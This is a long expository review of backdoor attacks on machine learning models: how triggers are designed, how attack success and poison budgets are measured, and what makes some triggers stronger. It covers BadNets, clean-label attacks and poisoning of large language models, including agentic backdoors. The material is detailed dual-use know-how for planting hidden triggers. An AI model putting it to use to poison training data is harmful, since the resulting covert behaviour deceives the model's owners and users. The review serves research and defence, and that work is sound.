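# Backdoor trigger design and the amount of poisoned training data a trigger needs

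## What is a backdoor trigger, and how are its power and its cost measured?

In machine learning, a backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a small patch on a photograph, a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, or a phrase in a text. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the model's training data. Much of the research since 2017 concerns how reliably a trigger works and how little tampered data it needs.

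### Poisoned training data

An image classifier typically learns from images that people have labeled, such as a photograph of a road sign with the label "stop sign". Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. The developer then measures accuracy on test images that were not used in training. Neither step checks why a feature goes with a label, so the model may come to rely on any feature that predicts the label well in the training data, even one that has nothing to do with road signs.

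*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of data poisoning in which a company floods someone's inbox with spam containing a competitor's name, until the spam filter associates the name with spam and discards the competitor's genuine messages. Some poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything, which its owner will probably notice. Others target a single chosen input. A backdoor attack is meant to work on any input to which the attacker adds the trigger.

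### BadNets

The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first backdoor attack on deep neural networks. *BadNets* considers a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network and pays a company to do it. The customer keeps back some images and accepts the network if it classifies them accurately enough. A dishonest company therefore has to deliver a network that passes this check but misclassifies images containing a pattern the company chose.

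Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. Their trigger was either one bright pixel or a small group of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which they had confirmed was always dark in the normal images. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger and a false label to the copies, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without poisoned data, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the false label. In a harder variant, the network had to label every triggered digit as the next one up, so it had to recognise the digit as well as the trigger. It failed to give the attacker's label on only 0.56% of triggered images, and its clean error was 0.48%, slightly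 lower than the unpoisoned network's 0.50%.

The best-known experiment by Gu and colleagues used American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and stop signs with the sticker were labelled as speed-limit signs in the training data. The three backdoored networks, one for each sticker design, classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

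The digit experiments were not designed to minimize the amount of poisoned data. The attack succeeded even when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set, though later attackers would consider that a large share.

### The trigger as a function

It helps to write the trigger as a function T, which takes a clean input x and returns a triggered one, x′. For a patch such as the BadNets sticker,

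x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

where t is the pattern, m is a mask of the same size as the image, and the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern's pixel replaces it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, use this formula and allow the mask any value in between, which makes it cover a good deal more than stickers. Set m to 0.2 everywhere and each pixel becomes four parts photograph to one part pattern. That is the blending method of Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, who blended a cartoon character or random noise into photographs of faces. Set m to 1 over the shape of a pair of glasses and to 0 elsewhere, and every face in the data can wear the same pair.

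A full-strength patch wipes out whatever lay beneath it. An added perturbation only shifts the existing values:

x′ = x + αv

The direction v has length one and sets how much each pixel changes relative to the others, and the trigger strength α sets how far the input moves in that direction. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) builds its theory on this form. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) had already used a practical version, based on a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern in the corner of the image. It added a fixed amount to the pixels under the pattern's white squares and subtracted the same amount under its black ones. The paper tried amounts as small as 16 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, where an amount of 255 gives the same result as pasting the pattern in.

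In text, T inserts something, such as a particular word or sentence, and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. A phrase is either present or absent, so the closest equivalent to α is the amount of added text, which gives much coarser control.

T can also change each input differently. Some attackers use a fixed rule to compute a new pattern for each image, so the trigger is the rule rather than any single pattern.

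### What the attacker controls

Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the whole training process, as a dishonest training company would have. In some of the digit experiments, they had to change the step size and batch size to make training converge. An attacker who can only add pictures to a dataset could not do this. Chen and colleagues studied that weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can add only a few examples. About 50 poisoned pictures among roughly 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90% on a face-recognition network.

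An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, lists malicious code and direct edits to a model's weights as other methods. Li and colleagues classify attack scenarios by what the victim gets from a third party. A victim who uses a third party's dataset still controls the training and can clean the data first, but one who uses a finished model controls very little and cannot even modify it if it runs behind an online service.

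Results for one kind of attacker may not hold for another. In Marksman, an earlier method, the attacker trains the trigger generator and the victim's classifier together. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead used Marksman's triggers to poison 1% of the images in a fixed dataset, then trained a classifier on it in the normal way. The triggers worked 32.77% of the time, compared with 99.87% for the old BadNets patch under the same conditions.

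Attackers also differ in what they do to the labels. BadNets uses dirty-label poisoning, in which the label doesn't match the image, such as a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Anyone who looks at both can see the mismatch, and Turner and colleagues showed that a reviewer can find some of these images by checking a small part of the dataset. They hid 100 mislabeled poisoned images among 50,000, trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy examples, and used it to rank the 50,000 by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the worst-fitting labels.

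In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct and a reviewer finds birds labelled as birds. The model learns the trigger much less strongly because it can classify those birds by their looks, as it does all the others. Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets method in this way and found that even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the classes they tried. Huang and colleagues gave each class its own patch, so that the attacker could pick any target, and used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The patches succeeded 99.60% of the time with false labels on 10% of the training set, but only 23.51% of the time with correct labels and 50% of the training set poisoned. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024)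 describes the same pattern across the literature, with clean-label attacks needing more poison and succeeding less often. Most clean-label research tries to narrow that gap.

### Measuring power

The obvious measure of a trigger is its attack success rate. Turner and colleagues define it as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

or in words: of the test inputs that do *not* belong to the target class, the share that the model f assigns to that class once they carry the trigger. The condition after the bar matters. With ten equally common classes, counting inputs that belonged to the target class anyway would give a useless trigger a score of about 10%.

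A high success rate is easy to achieve on its own, since a network that labels every picture "speed limit" scores 100% but is useless. Researchers therefore also measure clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which should match that of a model trained on unpoisoned data. The term has a slightly different meaning for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, and defined clean accuracy as the share of outputs that stay in the original language when the trigger is absent. This is a sensible check on the backdoor, but much narrower than a test of whether the model still works well in general.

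A trigger can pass both tests even when the poison contributes little to its success, because some patterns also fool clean models. Researchers therefore need a clean-model baseline, which is the trigger's success rate on a model trained without any poison. To measure it, Huang and colleagues trained two clean networks from different random starting points. They used one network to compute, for each image, a small change that pushed it towards the target class, then tested the changed images on the other network. They did the same with the BadNets patch, and repeated the tests for both triggers on networks trained with 1% of the images poisoned.

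| Trigger | Success on a clean model | Success on a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.52% | 99.87% |
| Computed for each image | 74.82% | 99.91% |

The poison accounts for nearly all of the patch's success but only about 25 points of the other trigger's, although the two are equal in the last column. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), the best success rate was already 45.65% before poisoning and was 98.98% after it. Even a plain sticker has some effect without poisoning, if only because it covers part of the sign. In a version of Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign attack that counted any wrong answer as a success, the network trained without poison fell from 90.0% accuracy on clean signs to 82.0% on stickered ones, while the backdoored network fell to 1.3%.

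The baseline can be high. Tao and colleagues searched an ordinary downloaded image classifier for weaknesses and found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that made it assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to one class. In a text classifier, a single everyday word changed the classification of 90% of film reviews. They found 315 such weaknesses in 56 models, call them natural backdoors, and consider them as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can exploit either. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) also found natural backdoors in a US intelligence community research programme. Their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* attributes them to shortcuts in clean data, such as cows that always stand on grass.

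Seddik and Seddik would not call this a backdoor at all, and their mathematics makes the distinction precise. For two bell-shaped clusters of data and no poison, they show that the trigger succeeds at the rate

Φ(−S − αTρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S measures how far apart the two classes lie, T is the size of the trigger direction relative to the noise in the data, and ρ is the alignment between the trigger and the difference between the classes. If ρ is zero, the trigger has no effect on the clean model, whatever its strength, and the formula gives the ordinary error rate, Φ(−S). If ρ is negative, the trigger points towards the target class, and a large enough α drives success to 100% without a single poisoned example. For the owner of a deployed system the quarrel over the name hardly matters. For anyone who wants to know what the poison achieved, the two effects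 have to be kept apart, and only the baseline does that.

Some researchers also test precision by checking whether patterns similar to the trigger activate the backdoor. If they do, someone is more likely to discover it by accident. Chen and colleagues tested their face recogniser with the wrong pair of glasses, and Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled the trigger.

### Measuring cost

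The attacker's cost also has two parts, the amount of poisoned data and the strength of the trigger. More poisoned data gives an auditor more to find, and a stronger trigger is easier to see. An attacker can often reduce one by increasing the other. The budget curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the smallest trigger strength that reaches a given success rate at each poison fraction.

Researchers measure a trigger's strength in different units, which can't be converted into one another. Tao and colleagues report the share of the image that a patch covers, Turner and colleagues report how much the pixels change, and Huang and colleagues report a limit on the change to any one pixel. Strength can also differ between training and use. Chen and colleagues blended glasses into 57 training pictures at 20% opacity, which made them hard to notice, and then used the same glasses at full opacity to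 set off the backdoor. This worked more than 90% of the time.

The amount of poison can be measured as a count or as a fraction of the training set. If an attacker plants 500 poisoned images, they make up 1% of a training set of 50,000 but only 0.05% of a set of a million, although the attacker has done the same work. An attack that needs to poison 1% of the data requires 500 poisoned images in the smaller set and 10,000 in the larger.

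The poisoning fraction also depends on whether it is measured against one class or the whole training set. In *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label attack, the same poisoned images make up 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, π is a share of the class from which the attacker takes examples. That class is half the data, so their 1% is 0.5% of the whole. Chen and colleagues' 50 pictures were less than 0.01% of a dataset of 1,283 people, with some 470 pictures each on average. But they added all 50 under one person's name, where they would make up around a tenth of an average person's pictures.

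Even a clearly stated poisoning percentage can mislead when the attacker runs the training. Huang and colleagues point out that Marksman poisons a share of each batch, the small group of images the network processes at one time, and chooses different images on each pass through the data. At 10% per batch, the network will have trained on practically every image both with and without the trigger after a hundred passes, whereas poisoning 10% of a fixed dataset puts the trigger on the same 10% of images in every pass.

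For language models, the poisoned fraction is usually measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a model's text is divided. Souly and colleagues planted 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens, in the training data of models of several sizes. These made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model, with 600 million weights, and 0.00016% for their largest, with 13 billion. The fraction differed by a factor of more than twenty although the count was the same, which is why it matters so much whether the count or the fraction determines if a backdoor works, and why researchers still dispute the question.

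## Why was trigger design studied less than ways of planting backdoors?

For image classifiers, it was roughly true in 2020 that trigger design was studied less than ways of planting backdoors, but this was no longer true by 2023, if trigger design means inventing new triggers. Researchers neglected for longer the narrower problem of how much poisoned data each trigger needs and why some need far less than others. Nobody seems to have counted papers on triggers against papers on planting, so most of the evidence comes from how reviewers organised the field and what they thought researchers had neglected.

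### From arbitrary choice to hot topic

In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) sorted attacks by where the attacker gains access to the model. The attacker may tamper with training software, train the model as a contractor, supply a finished model that others build on, slip data into a dataset as it is collected, join a group that trains a model together, or alter a model already in use. They listed the trigger's size, shape, position and transparency further down, as variations on a backdoor.

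Gao and colleagues also called the trigger "arbitrary", which they saw as an advantage for the attacker over a universal adversarial patch, a pattern computed to fool an ordinary model on almost any input. Such a patch has to suit the model it fools, whereas a backdoor attacker can pick any pattern and let the model learn it, so on this view the trigger needs little design.

In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues noted that three other reviews, including the one by Gao and colleagues, classified attacks only by what the attacker is able to do. They also classified attacks by whether the trigger is visible and whether an algorithm optimised it. They considered triggers the core of poisoning attacks, yet in a revision that cites papers from 2022, they wrote that most attackers designed triggers by rule of thumb or did not optimise them at all. Designers had considered only whether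 a trigger worked and whether people could see it. The survey lists the smallest fraction of data an attacker must poison among the questions still to explore.

By 2023 many researchers seemed to be working on trigger design. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) refers to a large body of work on better triggers. In *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) called trigger design a "hot topic" and the choice of which examples to poison "an under-explored area". They were introducing a method for choosing examples, so they had a reason to present that topic as neglected. Still, they cite many trigger designs, including warped images, rotations, reflections, style changes and patterns hidden in an image's frequencies.

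By 2023, researchers had invented new triggers faster than they had learned why some work better than others. *SoK*, a 2023 evaluation of image triggers by Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (not the 2025 review of defences with the same short title), found that attack papers used such inconsistent settings that comparing the attacks was difficult and sometimes impossible. Research had not yet established whether a trigger's size, position or colour, or the amount of poisoned data, contributed most to an attack's success. The team trained 11,120 backdoored models to compare these factors under the same conditions.

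### Simple patches left little to improve

One explanation is that hand-made triggers already worked. Most attackers used squares or other regular shapes. The BadNets patches succeeded almost every time when a tenth of the training set carried them, so a better design could hardly have raised the success rate. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, found that in most attacks a single-pixel trigger did about as well as a larger one.

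The same benchmark also shows that trigger design could improve attacks. Three of the five attacks compared became more successful when the trigger could take an irregular shape. The other two already succeeded almost every time with regular shapes, so any benefit would have been hard to see.

Experiments with word triggers can also suggest that the choice of trigger matters little. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor for language models in conversations of several turns. It reports similar success when the trigger word was replaced with two others, across four models and several poison fractions. All three triggers were single English words, a small part of the range of possible text triggers, but a researcher who saw this result would have little reason to spend months looking for a better word.

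This explanation works best for dirty-label attacks with plenty of poisoned data. Clean-label attackers started from low success rates, so they had good reason to look for stronger triggers, and some did. Two of the eight papers on optimised triggers that Li and colleagues discuss present clean-label attacks.

### What small budgets revealed in 2017

The choice of trigger matters a lot when less of the training data is poisoned. Chen and colleagues had evidence of this in the same year that BadNets came out. They thought it impractical to poison about 20% of a training set, as earlier attacks on machine learning had done, and tried to use as few poisoned examples as possible.

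Their smallest attack needed five poisoned images. They chose one photograph of a face as the key and made five copies of it, shifting each pixel by a random amount of up to 5 on the 0 to 255 scale. They labelled the copies with another person's name and added them to the roughly 600,000 training images. In all ten repetitions, the network then gave that name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poison. But the backdoor worked only on versions of that one photograph, which is much easier for a network to learn than a pattern that works on anyone's face.

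For triggers that work on any face, the choice of pattern made a large difference. The faintly blended glasses that needed only 57 poisoned examples were purple sunglasses, in a large or medium size. When Chen and colleagues tried black-framed reading glasses the same way, the large ones succeeded only 7.25% of the time with 57 examples. The black frames needed about ten times as many examples to match the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues, who had picked both pairs arbitrarily from pictures on the internet, suggested that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they covered more of the area around the eyes.

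With 577 poisoned examples, still less than 0.1% of the dataset, every pair of glasses tested passed 90%. A researcher who had used only that amount would have concluded that the choice of glasses hardly mattered.

An even larger gap appeared on a second network, in which every layer except the last had already been trained on clean faces. A cartoon character blended into the photographs needed 1,154 poisoned examples to reach 92.70%, while random noise reached 99.86% with 11. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the noise was stronger than the cartoon both in the training pictures (20% opacity against 5%) and in use (50% against 20%). However, Chen and colleagues found noise harder to notice than the cartoon at the same opacity, so an attacker could make it stronger with less risk of its being noticed. Neither pattern had a comparable advantage on the network trained from scratch, which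 suggests that the best trigger depends partly on the victim's model.

### Few image studies looked for the minimum

Later researchers could have followed this up by lowering the amount of poison until each trigger failed, but few did. The list of earlier attacks compiled by Abad, Tajalli and colleagues shows that researchers' use of a single fixed poison fraction only partly explains why.

Their list has 19 papers. One gives no poison fraction, and the entry for Chen and colleagues appears to be a mistake. It shows 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, which match the opacities of their blended triggers, but the poison in those experiments never exceeded about 0.2% of the dataset. Of the other 17 papers, 12 tested more than one fraction. But the lowest fraction tested was 10% or more in nine of the 17, between 1% and 5% in six, and under 1% in only two.

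So most researchers did vary the amount of poison, but over a range where a dirty-label attack was likely to work anyway. Testing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% can show that success rises with more poison, but not the amount below which the attack fails. It also can't reveal a difference like the one between the two pairs of glasses, which was already gone when 0.1% of the data carried the trigger.

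### Most design effort went into hiding

When researchers did work on the trigger itself, they usually tried to make it harder to see. The survey by Li and colleagues gives a rough measure of this. It discusses 18 papers on invisible attacks, including clean-label ones, and eight on optimised triggers. Six of those eight are also among the 18, so most of the work on optimised triggers also aimed to escape notice. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* tries to make a trigger that is both invisible and confined to a few pixels, which it says existing triggers could not be.

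Researchers did not always separate hiding a trigger from reducing the amount of poisoned data, perhaps because the two aims are related. Li and colleagues describe an attack as stealthier if it changes each image less or poisons fewer images. But an attacker often has to trade one for the other, so a paper that reports an invisible trigger at a 10% poison fraction has made progress only on hiding the trigger.

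Research on text has had the same priority. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) lists trigger design as an open challenge, meaning the design of triggers that are more covert and work in more settings. The concern is that an inserted phrase can make a sentence less fluent, change its meaning or let a defence detect the attack. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the move from rare words to triggers based on writing style or sentence structure as a gain in stealth, but it doesn't compare how many poisoned examples the old and new triggers need.

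### Optimisation needed a model and data

Computing a strong trigger usually requires a surrogate model, and training a good surrogate requires data like the victim's. These requirements were an obstacle, even though the idea of optimising triggers came early. Li and colleagues trace it to 2017, when another group computed a trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons in a network. But such triggers tended to suit one model and work less well on others.

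Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, show how much the surrogate can matter. They studied attackers who supply only part of the training data, as when a company combines its private pictures with others from the internet. Hand-made triggers lost much of their success as the number or variety of poisoned pictures fell. An optimised trigger still worked relatively well with little poison, but its surrogate had been trained on the whole training set, which such an attacker would never see. The researchers therefore replaced the surrogate with CLIP, a publicly available model that matches pictures to descriptions. This reduces the obstacle, because the attacker no longer needs the victim's full dataset.

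Comparing hand-made triggers never required a surrogate. Chen and colleagues compared two pairs of glasses as triggers without one, and without access to the victim's training data. The need for a surrogate helps to explain why few attackers optimised their triggers, but not why so few measured the ones they had.

Researchers also lacked a theory to help them decide what to measure. As late as May 2026, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* described existing work as largely experimental, or dependent on mathematical bounds for low-dimensional data. The paper asks whether a stronger trigger in the training data always makes a stronger attack, a basic question that was still open nine years after BadNets.

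### How many language-model papers measured efficiency

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 academic papers from 2018 onwards that met its criteria. It records 34 traits of each paper, including whether the paper evaluated how much training data an attacker must poison. It counts 28 papers (43%) under efficiency, 39 under hiding the poison in a model's input or output, and 35 under surviving defences. A paper could count under several headings.

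Even the 43% overstates interest in small budgets, because a paper could qualify by trying a few poison fractions, as most of the image papers did, without looking for the fraction at which the attack stopped working. Fendley and colleagues also recorded the amount of poison as a percentage, not as the absolute count that Souly and colleagues held constant across their models. Researchers commonly treated a 90% success rate as the sign of a working attack, but the fraction needed to reach it varied between datasets. On some datasets, success was high at every fraction tried, often for no known reason.

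The claim that trigger design is neglected therefore needs the same qualification for text as for images. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) notes that language-model researchers have tried many kinds of trigger, then examines which examples an attacker should poison. In the work that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, researchers less often measured how much poisoned data each kind of trigger needs.

Unlike most of the earlier image studies, some newer studies test amounts of poison small enough for the attack to fail. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and used a rare string of characters as the trigger. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked in at least one of 32 attempts on 20% of prompts, measured after the last stage of training. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. The paper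 ran each setting only once, so the exact amount of poison at which the backdoor fades is uncertain.

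## What makes one trigger pattern stronger than another?

Two triggers that appear in the same share of the training data can differ greatly in how often they work. This is partly due to visible properties such as size and colour. But the same square patch can work well on one dataset and fail on another, and training with a very strong trigger can produce a weaker attack than training with a fainter one.

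### Size and opacity

For their 2023 *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues took four standard image networks already trained on other photographs, kept most of the layers fixed and retrained the rest on poisoned data. The trigger was a square patch of varying size, position and colour. They added it to between 0.5% and 2% of the training images and gave those images false labels.

In one set of experiments, the trigger's size mattered more than the amount of poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training set poisoned, a black square succeeded about 40% of the time on one network when its sides were 6% of the image's width. At 8%, it succeeded more than 90% of the time, although it still covered only 0.64% of the image. On another network, the same increase in size raised the success rate from around 10% to more than 80%.

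The fixed layers may exaggerate the effect, because they can only pass on patterns they already respond to. When the team retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older network, the attack almost never worked. Size mattered much less in most of the *TrojanZoo* attacks.

Opacity has a more abrupt effect. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned 5% of a training set with a square patch and tested the network with the same patch at the same opacity. At an opacity of 0.3, the attack succeeded 11.75% of the time, little better than a random guess among ten classes. The success rate rose to 67.66% at 0.4 and 95.07% at 0.5. Making the patch fully opaque added less than five percentage points.

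The size of a text trigger doesn't reliably predict its success. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), shortening a meaningful trigger from 500 tokens to 100 raised its success rate from 90.9% to 98.2%.

### Position, colour and fine detail

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues found that no trigger position worked best on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, small squares worked better in the corners than in the middle of the picture, while the largest squares worked about equally well in either place. On TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, squares worked in the middle but mostly failed in the corners. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the subjects of those photographs are less often centred.

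Colour matters partly through contrast. On MNIST, a black square in the corner of an image changes almost nothing because the background is already black, and such triggers rarely worked, while white squares in the same place did work. But contrast can't explain every case. On one network trained on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the training set poisoned, the smallest black square succeeded about 10% of the time and the smallest white square almost 90%.

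Triggers also differ in how much fine detail they contain. A sum of waves can represent any image, with low frequencies capturing gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies capturing edges and speckle. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) examined eight kinds of trigger in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* and found strong high-frequency content in images carrying any of them. For example, a patch has sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures breaks up smooth areas.

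Zeng and colleagues tested whether a trigger needs fine detail by filtering it out of random patches and ordinary pictures, then using the smooth results as triggers to poison 10% of CIFAR-10. These triggers succeeded 75.54% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell to 76.29%, compared with 85.50% for a network trained without poison. A smooth trigger that they computed with an algorithm succeeded 97.25% of the time, with clean accuracy of 84.54%.

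A trigger can therefore be strong without fine detail, but an arbitrary smooth pattern is a poor replacement for the computed one. The computed trigger probably also had a high clean-model baseline, because the algorithm adjusted it until it fooled a clean network on a chosen share of images.

### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a network learns a trigger the way it learns any other useful feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made networks trained on the altered collection more likely to label it "cat". A reviewer who found pictures of cats wearing hats in the training data would be unable to tell whether an attacker had put them there.

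Natural backdoors work the same way as planted ones. An ordinary ImageNet classifier will often label a picture "tennis ball" if someone adds a tennis ball to it. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in general requires assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

This view lets them define strength in the same way for planted and natural features. Let g(k) be a network's average output on inputs with a feature, when exactly k training examples have that feature and the input itself is not among them. By "output" they mean the margin by which the network favours the label attached to the input. The feature's strength at k is then

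s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the amount that one more example adds. A single extra picture of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve a network's accuracy on that breed, while another picture with grass in it changes very little.

Khaddaj and colleagues added a small red square to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same false label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so that the number of poisoned images varied by chance. The more poisoned images a network was trained on, the larger its margin for the attacker's label on images with the square. Its margins on clean images did not change.

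A trigger's strength in this sense depends on how much poisoned data the training set already contains. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the training set, the backdoor cut accuracy on triggered images to 12.92%, yet the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The networks had already learned the trigger, so more poisoned examples had almost no further effect.

That case also exposes a gap in the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues, who propose to find poisoned images by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They reason that if a trigger does nothing without poison and works well with p poisoned examples, the output must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. But this doesn't show that the output rises steeply at k, the number of poisoned examples where they measure it.

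In seven of their eight attacks, estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with scores of at least 97.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score was only 60.9 in the 5% attack above, but it rose to 99.34 when they trained each network on 30% of the data instead of half, which left fewer poisoned images in each training set.

### A linear model with a fixed test trigger

Khaddaj and colleagues measured how quickly a network learns a given pattern, but their measurements don't predict which patterns it will learn quickly. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn and colleagues, May 2026) addresses that question with a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

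The data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, centred at μ and −μ with the same spread. The attacker takes examples from the negative class, making up a fraction π of the whole training set, adds αv to each and relabels them as positive. The victim then trains a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features of an input x, θ·x, and predicts the positive class if the sum is positive. Training penalises large weights.

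The trigger has a fixed strength, α_test, when the attacker uses the backdoor, but the attacker can choose its strength α in the training data. Flynn and colleagues have in mind a trigger like a sticker on a stop sign, which can only be so large. They also assume that v is unrelated to the difference between the classes. This makes ρ zero in Seddik and Seddik's formula for a clean model, so any effect of the trigger comes from the poison.

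Success depends on two quantities. One is h = θ·v, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction, and the other is m = θ·μ, the weight that it gives to the real difference between the classes. The attack success rate is

Φ((α_test·h − m)/σ)

where σ is the spread of the classifier's scores. The trigger pushes the input towards the attacker's class by α_test·h, while the input's real features hold it back by m.

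Flynn and colleagues derive three results.

**Clean accuracy rises with α.** At α = 0 the poisoned examples are simply mislabelled, so they contradict the clean ones and reduce m. With a strong trigger, the classifier can account for them through v alone, and m returns to the value it would have had without them. A larger m helps because limited training data leaves random errors in the weights that don't shrink in proportion to m, so the signal is easier to tell from the noise when m is larger. These errors made up 19.67% of the variance of the scores when Flynn and colleagues applied their equations to CIFAR-10. With unlimited data, a smaller m would do no harm, because the useful part of the score and its spread would shrink together.

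**Attack success rises with α, peaks and then falls.** If training minimises squared error, the weight on the trigger is very nearly

h(α) = Aα/(B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poison fraction and the penalty on weights. When α is small, the poisoned examples look like ordinary negative ones, and the classifier can learn little about v from them. When α is large, a tiny weight on v is enough to classify them correctly, so training never gives v a large weight. The peak lies at α = √(B/C). More poison moves the peak towards weaker triggers and, if α is large enough, even lowers h.

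**The best direction is the one in which the data vary least.** If v is one of the data's principal axes and the variance along it is s², then A and C both contain the factor 1/(λ + τs²), but B doesn't. Here λ is the penalty on weights and τ is a positive number that doesn't depend on α. A smaller s² therefore gives a larger h at every α. This is because a weight on a direction in which the data vary a lot makes the score noisier on every clean example, so training keeps that weight low. The same weight adds almost no noise in a direction with little variation.

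This third result fits some of the image experiments. The corners of MNIST images are nearly always black, so their pixels hardly vary, and small white squares worked better there than in the middle. The result may also help explain why so many successful triggers contain fine detail, since photographs have little energy at high frequencies. It doesn't explain why corner squares failed on TinyImageNet. In those experiments, the fixed layers transformed each picture before the trainable layers used it, so the variation of the raw pixels may have been the wrong thing to measure.

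### The check on a deep network

Flynn and colleagues tested all three results on ResNet-18, a standard deep network, using only the airplane and automobile classes of CIFAR-10. They added a two-by-two-pixel patch to the corner of some airplane pictures, relabelled these as automobiles, and set the poison fraction at 5%. They tried 20 values of α from 0 to 1.5, used α_test = 0.5 in every test, and averaged the results over 25 runs. An α of 0.5 shifts each colour value under the patch by about 37 on the 0 to 255 scale, and an α of 1.5 shifts it by about 110.

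As α increased, clean accuracy rose, while attack success peaked and then declined. A further experiment set both strengths to 0.5 and replaced the patch with 20 directions chosen to cover the full range of variation in the data. The attack worked best in the low-variance directions.

This is good evidence that the results don't depend on the classifier being linear. But it covers only one network, two classes and one poison fraction, and the experiment on training strength used a single patch.

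### Why "stronger is better" can also be right

The formula for h can account for both the fall in success at high α and the experiments on size and opacity, in which stronger triggers did better. With A = B = 1 and C = 0.25, the peak is at α = 2. The third column below shows the push from a test trigger that stays at strength 2, and the last column shows the push from one that always matches the training trigger.

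| Training strength α | Weight h | Push from a fixed test trigger, 2h | Push from a matching test trigger, αh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 3.76 |

With the fixed test trigger, raising α from 2 to 8 cuts the push by more than half. With the matching trigger, the push keeps growing because α rises faster than h falls, but each increase in α adds less as the push approaches its ceiling of A/C = 4.

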